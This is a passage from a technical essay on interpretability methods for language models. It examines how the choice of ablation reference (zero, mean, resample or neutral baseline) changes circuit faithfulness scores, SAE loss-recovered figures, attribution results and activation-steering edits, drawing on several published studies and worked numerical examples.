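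They avoided error nodes by using only four SAEs, placed about ten layers apart on the residual stream, so that fewer errors could accumulate. One of their circuits recovered 95% of the model's performance with fewer than 20 features in total. However, such a circuit shows only which information the model needs at those four points, not how or where the model computes it.

### Faithfulness

The usual score for a circuit is its faithfulness:

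$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is a measure of performance, such as the model's log probability for the right verb minus its log probability for the wrong one. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit with everything else ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit.

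The reference value affects the score twice. It determines $m(\varnothing)$, and it also affects $m(C)$, because the circuit has to work alongside all the ablated features. In this example with invented figures, the two effects pull in opposite directions:

| Ablation | Full model | Empty circuit | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 0 | 3 | 75% |
| Zero | 4 | −4 | 2.4 | 80% |

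The circuit performs worse under zero ablation but gets a higher score, because zero ablation lowers the empty circuit's performance even more. Caples and colleagues use a simpler definition, the circuit's performance divided by the full model's. With that definition, zero ablation would give the lower score, 60% compared with 75%.

Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness for subject-verb agreement, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which must continue with "does" rather than "do". A feature circuit with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance on new sentences, while a neuron circuit needed about 1,500 to account for half. The comparison favours features somewhat, because one error node holds a whole vector. The circuit they interpreted by hand, for agreement across a relative clause, had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it accounts for about a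 fifth of the difference between the empty circuit and the full model.

They also ran the test in reverse, ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. The same formula then measures completeness, with an ideal score of 0. Ablating only a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with all the errors in place.

### Loss recovered

A similar score, loss recovered, rates a whole SAE. Researchers replace a layer's activation vectors with the SAE's reconstructions and measure the model's loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$. They compare it with the original loss, $L_M$, and with the loss after full ablation of the layer, $L_\varnothing$:

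$$\frac{L_\varnothing - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_\varnothing - L_M}.$$

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the original loss is 3.0 and the loss with the SAE is 3.3. If full ablation raises the loss to 12, the SAE recovers 8.7 out of 9, or 96.7%. If full ablation raises it only to 8, the same SAE recovers 4.7 out of 5, or 94%, although it still adds 0.3 to the original loss. A better SAE, with a loss of 3.2, would recover 96% when full ablation gives 8, and so would look worse than the first SAE does when full ablation gives 12.

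References can differ this much in practice, as Delisle and Tan's two averages for the dominant direction in Qwen-2.5-7B did.

"Full ablation" can mean setting the activation vector to zero, setting it to its average, or switching off every feature, which leaves only $b$. The last option scores each SAE against its own reference. An SAE whose centre is a poor substitute for a normal activation would tend to have a higher $L_\varnothing$, and therefore a better score, than an equally accurate SAE with a good centre. Reporting the three losses along with the percentage avoids this problem, because the increase from 3.0 to 3.3 doesn't depend on the reference.

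### Features that stay constant across a task

In one task that Caples and colleagues studied, the model looks up a name in a Python dictionary. It should predict the first digit of the stored number or, if the name is missing, "Traceback", the word that begins an error message. Every prompt is Python code, so mean ablation over the task would leave a constant feature for Python unchanged, just as it would the French feature on French text. A search for the smallest circuit can therefore drop the Python feature without changing the model's output.

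Caples and colleagues chose mean ablation because, they argue, zero ablation would require the circuit to include every feature that the model uses for any part of the task, including many that are the same in all the prompts and of little interest.

The circuit relied on features that detect repeated tokens, wherever the repetition occurs. This suggested that a dictionary with the name as a stored value instead of a key could mislead the model. On one such prompt, the full model gave the correct answer, "Traceback", a probability of 7.8% and the digit 1 a probability of 66%.

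But a constant feature may be necessary. Suppose the score for "Traceback" is the product of two feature strengths, one for Python, which is always 10, and one for a missing name, which is either 0 or 1. Under mean ablation, the missing-name feature is a perfect circuit by itself, because the Python feature stays at 10. Under zero ablation, the score is always 0 unless the circuit also includes the Python feature. The completeness test wouldn't reveal the omission if it used the same averages, since replacing the Python feature with its mean changes nothing. So the claim that fewer than 20 features are enough means they are enough while all the other features stay at their averages for this task.

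Averaging over general text would change the result, because the Python feature's average would then be low. A separate average for each token position requires prompts that follow a template. Caples and colleagues expect to need zero ablation for less regular text, though a single average over all positions is another option.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined the disagreement between resample ablation and zero ablation in a tiny transformer. Its weights came from a program instead of training, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position, the transformer outputs the share of earlier characters that are the letter x. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The smallest circuit omits this connection under resample ablation, which leaves the position information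 intact, but has to include it under zero ablation, which destroys that information.

Earlier researchers treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer and concluded that three automatic search methods, all based on resample ablation, failed to recover it fully. When Miller and colleagues instead used the resample-ablation circuit as the correct answer and ran all three methods on connections, every method recovered it perfectly.

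They conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. When the task is to complete a sentence with the right name, zero ablation suits researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that decides the next word is a name, and mean ablation suits those who take that mechanism for granted.

### OpenAI's defence of mean ablation

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2025) presents a method for finding small circuits without SAEs. The team trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest models, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the task loss to 0.15 with every other neuron or channel frozen at its average over the pretraining data.

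These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those from ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss. The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

An average over all the pretraining data preserves less than an average over one task, but it still preserves anything that all the data share. A node that indicated Python code would be constant here too, because the models were trained only on Python code.

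Gao, Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is a weaker test than causal scrubbing, a standard from 2022. Causal scrubbing requires that a supposedly irrelevant node can take any value from the training data without affecting the result, not just the average. In early experiments, this was much harder to satisfy, and their circuits do not fully meet the standard. They answer three objections to using the mean:

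- It may put the model in an unnatural state. They reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the nodes outside it, and that it should then hurt performance much more often than help.
- It may change measured performance unpredictably. They expect this to add noise and make circuits look worse on average, not better.
- It may remove variation that the model needs. As a partial safeguard, they also ablated each circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact, and performance fell sharply.

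The first two replies are most convincing for a circuit chosen in advance. A search over many circuits can favour those that happen to benefit from the frozen values. New test prompts wouldn't expose this, because the frozen values stay the same. The third check shows that the circuit matters, but not that it would still work with other values outside it.

The paper has a stronger argument against replacing values with those from a paired prompt. In one task, the model must determine whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping values between them doesn't reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name. Good scores were easier to get with this method, but the researchers found the circuits unsatisfying. Caples and colleagues consider it an advantage that constant features drop out of a circuit, but here the constant part was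 a step in the model's algorithm.

### How scores shifted in GPT-2

The best-known circuit in a language model is a set of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that completes sentences about one person giving something to another. "Interpretability in the Wild" replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences containing three different names, and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

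In 2024, Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes to the method:

- Ablating individual connections between components, instead of whole components, gave substantially higher scores. With the token positions that the discoverers had specified, the median was well over 100%.
- Ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only outside the specified positions.
- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole components.
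- Scores rose steadily with the number of sentences in the average.

The last two results may have a common cause. If a component's value has variance $\text{Var}(a)$ and the replacement is the average of $n$ independent examples, the average squared edit is

$$\text{Var}(a)\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

With $n = 1$, this is resample ablation, which doubles the edit, as described earlier. The circuit's discoverers averaged over about seven sentences per template, which makes the edit about 14% larger than the minimum. An average over so few sentences also contains traces of the particular names in them.

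Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave much higher scores than averaging first and then calculating the percentage. Scores for single sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, because the formula divides by the full model's preference, which is sometimes close to zero. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend looking at individual cases as well as the average.

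### Zero ablation needs larger circuits

The previous experiment scored one fixed circuit in several ways. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, instead searched for a circuit separately with each kind of ablation. They worked backwards through GPT-2 small, ablating one component at a time and permanently removing it if the model's predictions changed by less than a chosen threshold. The model's task was to predict the third letter of an acronym.

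Zero ablation could remove up to about 20% of the model's parameters, not counting its vocabulary tables, before accuracy collapsed. Mean ablation removed 33% and kept 100% accuracy, although only 2 of the 144 attention heads remained. When MLP blocks could also be removed, mean ablation made the model 66% smaller, with 83.6% accuracy.

García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that zero ablation is more likely than mean ablation to give later components inputs unlike those they normally receive. Another possible explanation is that the model needs the constant part of the removed heads' output. Mean ablation keeps that part, because the smaller model stores each removed head's average output, which takes few parameters, and adds it to the residual stream on every input. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

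### The reference used to choose the circuit

Researchers often choose a circuit with one reference and score it with another. Marks and colleagues selected features for subject-verb agreement by estimating the effect of swapping in values from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number, then used average values as the reference when calculating faithfulness.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same sentences to compare neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They chose nodes with integrated gradients or with relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one backward pass through a simplified version of the model. With RelP, about 200 neurons from inside the MLP blocks gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. In one set of tests without paired sentences, they chose nodes using zero as the baseline and scored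 the circuits with mean and zero ablation. Under both ablations, neurons from inside the MLP blocks gave the smallest circuits, and RelP did better than integrated gradients.

Circuits seem to score better when the attribution method and the test use the same reference. Arora and colleagues also report results from a public benchmark that replaces everything outside the circuit with values from a paired prompt. Its score is the average distance from perfect faithfulness over many circuit sizes, so lower is better. One gradient method averaged 0.15 when it estimated effects relative to the mean and 0.08 when it used the paired prompt, and the paired prompt gave better scores on all five tasks. This fits the earlier algebra, in which deletion tests favour attributions that use the same reference as the test.

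### Where zero and mean ablation mostly agree

The broadest comparison, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), covers five language models with up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. Its circuits were made of either components (attention heads and MLP blocks) or single neurons. For each prompt, Li and Subramani selected the 10% of these units with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of its prompts.

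They then ablated each circuit and measured how much accuracy fell on its own task and on the other five, which gave 180 accuracy drops per condition. The table shows the correlation between the drops under zero ablation and those under mean ablation, along with the specificity gap, which is how many more percentage points of accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating another task's. EAP-IG is a form of integrated gradients.

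| Units | Chosen by | Correlation | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 0.97 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components | RelP | 0.97 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.86 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.80 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

With either ablation, circuits of neurons are fairly specific to their tasks and circuits of components are not. The sizes of the effects are less stable. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gap for neurons chosen by EAP-IG was 19.9 points under zero ablation and 32.2 under mean ablation. A high correlation doesn't rule out such differences, because multiplying every drop by the same factor leaves the correlation unchanged.

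The attribution method affected the circuits themselves far more. For the same task, the two methods' component circuits shared only 23% of their combined units, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

These results don't contradict the evidence from GPT-2, because Li and Subramani tested whether a circuit is necessary, not whether it is sufficient. They replaced a small part of the model and left the rest running normally. A sufficiency test replaces nearly everything else, which gives the reference value much more influence. They also used the same circuits for both ablations, so they did not test whether searching with each ablation would find different circuits.

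The experiment with SAE features covered only Gemma 2 2B and used only zero ablation, keeping the reconstruction error at its original value. The feature circuits were about as necessary and specific as the neuron circuits, with a tenth as many units, but the experiment doesn't show whether mean ablation would have given the same result.

One of its findings may seem relevant to constant features. When the model had to complete a sentence with the right name, ablating the 256 features that most prompts shared left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features made the correct name at least 100,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the others identify the name.

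But this doesn't show that the model can do without constant features. The attribution method scored only features whose strength differed between a prompt and the same prompt with the names swapped. A feature with the same strength in both could not enter a circuit, so the experiment never ablated it.

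## Is there a correct origin?

A circuit for a coding task can include a feature for Python under zero ablation and leave it out under mean ablation, even if both measurements are accurate. To prefer one result, a researcher needs a reason to prefer one origin. There are arguments for zero, for a typical value, and for a value that meets some criterion. A fourth view is that the correct origin depends on what the comparison is for.

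### Zero as absence

The argument for zero as the origin is that a feature's strength can't be negative, it is zero on most inputs, and a strength of zero means that whatever the feature represents is absent. So if removing a feature means making it absent, its strength should be set to zero.

The first premise holds for the usual SAE designs, but not for all of them. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) trained SAEs that keep the $k$ strengths with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. One feature was positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. Setting such a feature to zero in a sentence about a man removes "man" and also moves the sentence towards one about a woman.

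Features like this one may be uncommon. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, also let each feature take positive and negative values. In a blinded audit of their own SAEs and others, they rarely found a feature whose two sides had meanings that a person could name as opposites. Yet, unlike a pair of "opposite" non-negative features, a single signed feature could push the model's output in two directions, so zero is a point in the middle of its scale.

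The strongest objection is to the third premise. What counts as absence depends on the centre, as the example of two kinds of input shows. When the centre was on the more common kind, zero strength meant "the usual case", so a researcher who read it as absence would have been wrong.

The choice between zero and the mean hardly matters for a single rare feature if the centre is near ordinary inputs, because zero and mean ablation then make almost the same edit. This defence of zero doesn't extend to dense features, or to circuits, where thousands of small shifts can add up. It also fails if the centre is at one of the rare inputs, because the dictionary then needs a feature for the other 99% of inputs.

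### The typical value

The case for a typical value is that it should keep the network closer to states that occurred in training. If an ablation produces a state unlike any of those, the output may change because the state is unfamiliar, even if the removed feature didn't matter.

The mean is the closest constant reference value in the sense that it minimizes the average squared edit. But a point can be close to many states on average without resembling any of them. In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give the example of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs whose average is a uniform grey image.

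What counts as "typical" also depends on which inputs go into the average. A language model's training data probably included both general text and Python code, so familiarity isn't a reason to choose the average for one over the average for the other.

Instead of using an average, we could take the replacement value from a closely matching real input, but the closest matches remove almost nothing. We can therefore use familiarity to reject some reference values, such as a strength far above anything the feature reaches, but not to choose a single value from the rest.

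### An origin fixed by a criterion

A third approach is to state what an origin should achieve and then calculate the origin that achieves it. Optimal ablation chooses the origin that does the least damage. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) instead proposes that the model's output at the baseline should be neutral, meaning that the model's user decides one way above that value and the other way below it.

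For example, suppose a bank refuses a loan when a model gives more than a 50% chance of default. The model uses debt and income, both rescaled so that they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and calculates the log-odds of default as

$$3 \times \text{debt} - \text{income} - 0.6.$$

Log-odds of zero correspond to a 50% chance, so any applicant on the line where this formula gives zero is neutral. One neutral applicant has a debt of 0.4 and an income of 0.6, and another has a debt of 0.2 and no income. For an applicant with a debt of 0.8 and an income of 0.5, the log-odds are 1.3, and the two baselines divide them differently:

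| Neutral baseline | Contribution of debt | Contribution of income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt 0.4, income 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Debt 0.2, income 0 | 1.8 | −0.5 | 1.3 |

Income counts slightly against the applicant in the first row and in their favour in the second. Requiring the origin to be neutral fixes the total but not how it is divided among the inputs.

Izzo and colleagues narrow the choice with what they call fair baselines. They set every feature that raises the output to the same percentile $p$ of its distribution, and every feature that lowers the output to percentile $100 - p$. They then increase $p$ from 0, which raises the output, until the output is neutral. In the loan example, the output is neutral at the 40th percentile of debt and the 60th percentile of income, which is the baseline in the first row.

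They tested the method on small neural networks, using artificial data and credit card default records. In one test, they replaced features with their baseline values and measured how far the log-odds were from zero. Only the neutral baseline brought this distance steadily down to zero on both datasets. It had to reach zero once every feature was replaced, because a neutral baseline is defined as an input that gives a neutral output. In another test, they replaced the highest-ranked features with averages and retrained the network. Baselines sampled from the data did best on the artificial datasets, and the neutral baseline did best on the credit card records. Neutrality seems to help more by giving the total a clear meaning, the distance from the bank's threshold, than by ranking the features better.

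### Is "neutral" defined for a language model?

A language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and usually nobody makes a yes-or-no decision at a fixed threshold. "Neutral" could mean at least three things:

- Every token is equally likely. This is a long way from any normal prediction.
- Every token has its average frequency in general text. This is more typical, but it favours common words, so it isn't neutral between a common word and a rare one.
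- Two chosen tokens are equally likely, for example "does" and "do". This gives a clear zero, but somebody has to choose the tokens, and a state that is neutral between "does" and "do" may strongly favour "does" over "did".

The third meaning is usable, and it matches the difference in log probability that researchers already use to score circuits. But it defines neutrality only for a pair of answers, not for the model as a whole.

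Finding a neutral code is harder still. The proof that a fair and neutral baseline exists assumes a one-layer network whose output never falls as a feature with a positive weight rises, and features whose values are spread continuously. A feature that is off on 99% of tokens fails the last condition, because its value is zero at every percentile up to the 99th. As $p$ rises from 1 to 99, rare features like this one stay at zero and only more common features move. Over most of its range, the search would therefore leave rare features at zero, in line with the case for zero, but give dense features values that no particular argument supports.

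Izzo and colleagues extend the method to deeper networks by treating each neuron as a small one-layer network, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. They leave recurrent networks and models that predict a quantity instead of a class to later work.

### Different criteria choose different origins

Even where one criterion gives an answer, another reasonable criterion may give a different one. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight definitions of an absent feature, including zeros, averages and several kinds of sampling, in models that assess risks such as fraud and unpaid loans. It reports automatic tests and 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts.

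None of the eight definitions of an absent feature scored best on every test. Setting absent features to zero scored best on a deletion test, and sampling them from cases with particular model outputs scored best on an insertion test, but reviewers found both kinds of explanation confusing. They rated explanations clearest when the method sampled each absent feature independently. No definition reliably made the reviewers' decisions more accurate, although several made the reviewers more confident.

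These results come from models of tabular data and may differ for SAE features, but they illustrate a general difficulty. Choosing an origin by its test score still requires choosing a test, and tests have their own reference values, as the previous sections described.

The best reply is that a criterion doesn't have to suit every purpose. A loan applicant who asks why the bank refused wants to know what pushed the estimate past the bank's threshold, and a neutral baseline shows that. But this reply justifies the criterion by its purpose, so anyone who gives it already accepts much of the fourth view.

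### The origin as part of the question

Many causal questions involve a comparison. Suppose a language model continues "The athlete that the managers like" with "does". To explain why it produced "does" rather than "do", a suitable reference is the same sentence with "athletes". A feature for singular subjects can then receive credit because its strength differs between the two sentences, while a feature for "a verb comes next" receives almost none because it is about equally strong in both.

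If the question is why the model chose "does" rather than "under", the reference should be a text in which a preposition is likely. With that reference, the verb feature can receive most of the credit. An explanation based on a different reference can also be true of the same model and prediction.

Sarpong and Commey defend this view for attribution methods in general. Their example, like the earlier one for Shapley values, is a product of two inputs whose shares of the credit change with the baseline. They consider the different answers valid because changing the baseline changes the question. On this view, even the change of sign in the earlier example isn't a contradiction.

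The survey concludes that dependence on a baseline is a fault only when researchers don't state the baseline or when they present a result that depends on one as canonical. Otherwise it is "the correct behaviour". Similarly, disagreements between methods tell us about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline and the other choices that define them. The survey excludes SAEs on the grounds that they address what a model computes instead of which inputs mattered for a prediction. But calculating contributions from SAE features involves the same formulas, so the same argument applies.

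A claim about a feature's importance can be objectively true even if it is relative to an origin. Similarly, a town can be 300 km from one city and 20 km from another, and both distances are facts, even though "the town is far away" is incomplete. This partly answers the objection that, if no origin is correct, researchers would always have to specify a comparison when they say a model relies on a feature.

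Stating the baseline doesn't stop a researcher from trying several references and reporting the one that gives the desired answer. Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist covers the baseline and, if there are many, their distribution and number, but not why the researcher chose them or whether others gave a different result. A clearly stated baseline can also be useless, like the blood sugar level of 0 that hid a patient's risk. The fourth view is strongest if it also requires the researcher to choose a reference that fits the question, and to do so before seeing the results.

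### A test case: four ways to edit one direction

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) shows what can happen when a steering method includes a reference point that nobody chose deliberately. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activation vectors. The paper compares several edits along a single direction $r$, which is the average activation vector for prompts on which the model shows a behaviour minus the average for prompts on which it doesn't.

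Let $P$ be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector along $r$. The edits that they discuss are all special cases of

$$v' = v - Pv + Pv_0 + \alpha r,$$

except that simple addition leaves out the two middle terms. Here $v$ is the original activation vector, $v_0$ is the reference point and $\alpha$ is the strength of the behaviour after the edit. The function is affine, meaning linear plus a constant, and the constant comes from $v_0$.

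In an example with invented numbers, the average position along $r$, measured from the zero vector, is 14 with the behaviour and 10 without it, so $r$ has a length of 4. The table shows where each edit puts an activation that starts at 13.

| Edit | Reference point | New position |
|---|---|---|
| Add $r$ | None | 17 |
| Project out $r$ | The zero vector | 0 |
| Project out $r$, then add $r$ | The zero vector | 4 |
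| Affine edit, $\alpha = 0$ | The average without the behaviour | 10 |
| Affine edit, $\alpha = 1$ | The average without the behaviour | 14 |

Projection is meant to remove the behaviour, but here it moves the activation by 13, more than three times the distance between the two averages, and leaves it far from both sets of prompts. Marshall and colleagues object that projection treats the zero vector as a "default value" without justification. In one of their models, a recurrent network called Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, projection alone produced strings of meaningless characters, while the affine edit produced coherent text. The activations suggested that projection was too strong an edit.

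The abstract refers to "models" with this problem, but the paper documents it in only one, and earlier researchers had used projection successfully on others. The results probably differ because the zero vector lies close to the ordinary range along $r$ in some models and far from it in others. Many transformers rescale each activation vector by its length measured from zero, but that doesn't make zero the point where a particular behaviour is absent.

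This is good evidence against using the zero vector by default, and it supports the concern about unfamiliar states. It is weaker evidence for the mean, because $v_0$ was the average of one chosen set of prompts, and the study didn't compare it with an average over general text. The strengths that worked best were slightly below 0 and slightly above 1, so the two averages weren't exactly where the behaviour was fully off and fully on.

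The two averages are also interchangeable as origins. If $v_0$ were the average with the behaviour, position 14 would have a strength of 0 and position 10 a strength of −1, but the same edits would be possible. Reporting that an edit moved the activation from 13 to 10 describes the edit completely, while reporting only that it "removed the behaviour" leaves out where the activation started and ended.

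### Differences that cancel the centre

Subtracting one activation vector from another removes the centre altogether. If an SAE reconstructs both vectors perfectly, with strengths $z_i$ and $z'_i$, then

$$x - x' = \Big(b + \sum_i z_i d_i\Big) - \Big(b + \sum_i z'_i d_i\Big) = \sum_i (z_i - z'_i)\,d_i.$$

Daniel (2024) uses this argument in a post about the directions GPT-2 is most sensitive to, and notes that some of the differences in strength will be negative. The left-hand side depends only on the network, but the individual differences on the right still depend on the dictionary, and so on the centre used to train it.

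The features needed to describe two activations at positions 3 and 7 along a line depend on the origin. If the origin is below 3, the dictionary needs only an "up" feature. If it is above 7, the dictionary needs only a "down" feature, and if it is between the two activations, the dictionary needs both.

| Centre | Code at 3 | Code at 7 | Change in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Up" at 3 | "Up" at 7 | "Up" rises by 4 |
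| 5 | "Down" at 2 | "Up" at 2 | "Down" falls by 2, "up" rises by 2 |
| 10 | "Down" at 7 | "Down" at 3 | "Down" falls by 4 |

The activation moves up by 4 in every row, but one feature changes in the first and last rows and two change in the middle row. If each feature needs a strength of at least 2.5 to fire, both codes are empty with the centre at 5, so comparing them shows no difference. With a smaller shift that puts the centre at 2, and no threshold, the "up" feature has strengths of 1 and 5, which still differ by 4. Moving the centre along a feature's direction doesn't affect the change in that feature's strength as long as the feature stays on for both inputs.

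Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found that feeding the difference vector itself into the SAE gives misleading results. They averaged the differences between activation vectors for 340 pairs of prompts and put the result through a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The most active feature had a strength of 95, but it also had a strength of 89 when the input was a vector of zeros. Four of the five most active features were the same for both inputs.

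The encoder was trained on activation vectors that all contain a shared component. This component makes a strongly negative contribution to the most active feature's pre-activation, which a large positive encoder bias normally cancels. Subtraction removed the component from the difference vector, so the bias had nothing to cancel and the feature fired. Making the difference vector longer didn't help, because the shared component was still missing.

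The SAE also couldn't represent negative changes. Among the features that fired on either prompt in the pairs, 51.2% fired more strongly on the prompts the researchers subtracted. Such a feature needs a negative coefficient, which an ordinary SAE can't produce. In one case, the SAE instead activated an unrelated feature that pointed in nearly the opposite direction and rarely fired on either kind of prompt.

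Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two activation vectors separately and subtracting the codes. Both inputs are then ordinary activations, and the differences between codes can be negative. They hadn't yet tested the method, and it includes the errors of two reconstructions instead of one. The result also still depends on the centre, as the table shows.

A difference vector doesn't have a fixed effect on the output either, because the effect depends on the activation it is added to. Daniel moved GPT-2's activation vectors by equal distances in different directions. Moving an activation towards another real activation changed the predictions more, on average, than moving it along the difference between two unrelated ones. Only the first kind of move subtracts part of the original activation. Earlier evidence that the model is especially sensitive to directions between real activations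 came from the first kind of move. With the second kind, much of the difference in effect between these directions and artificial ones disappeared.

### Which claims need a stated origin

A claim that specifies both points being compared needs no further origin. For example, moving the SAE's centre does not change the difference between two activation vectors, the change in output from one prompt to another, or the effect of moving a given activation to a given new position.

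Other claims hold over a range of origins, and a researcher can test them across that range. If the output changes by $w$ for each unit of a feature's strength $z$, the feature contributes $w(z - r)$ relative to the reference value $r$. Suppose $w$ is 0.5 and the reasonable reference values for a rare feature run from 0 to 2. At a strength of 10, the feature contributes between 4 and 5, so its sign and approximate size are the same for any reasonable reference value. For a dense feature with the same $w$, a strength of 5 and reasonable reference values from 0 to 8, the contribution runs from 2.5 to −1.5, so its sign depends on the choice. When features interact, the researcher also has to vary the other features' reference values.

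Which origin is reasonable also depends on the purpose. A feature can be important relative to any ordinary text without being important for the difference between two particular prompts, since it may be equally strong on both.

The claims in this table are incomplete without the information on the right.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The feature is silent on this input | The SAE's centre, and the level at which the feature fires |
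| These two features are opposites | The SAE's centre |
| Removing the feature has no effect | The reference value, and the data behind it if it is an average or a sample |
| The feature contributes 3 to the output | The baseline |
| These 20 features are enough for the task | The values at which all the other features were held |
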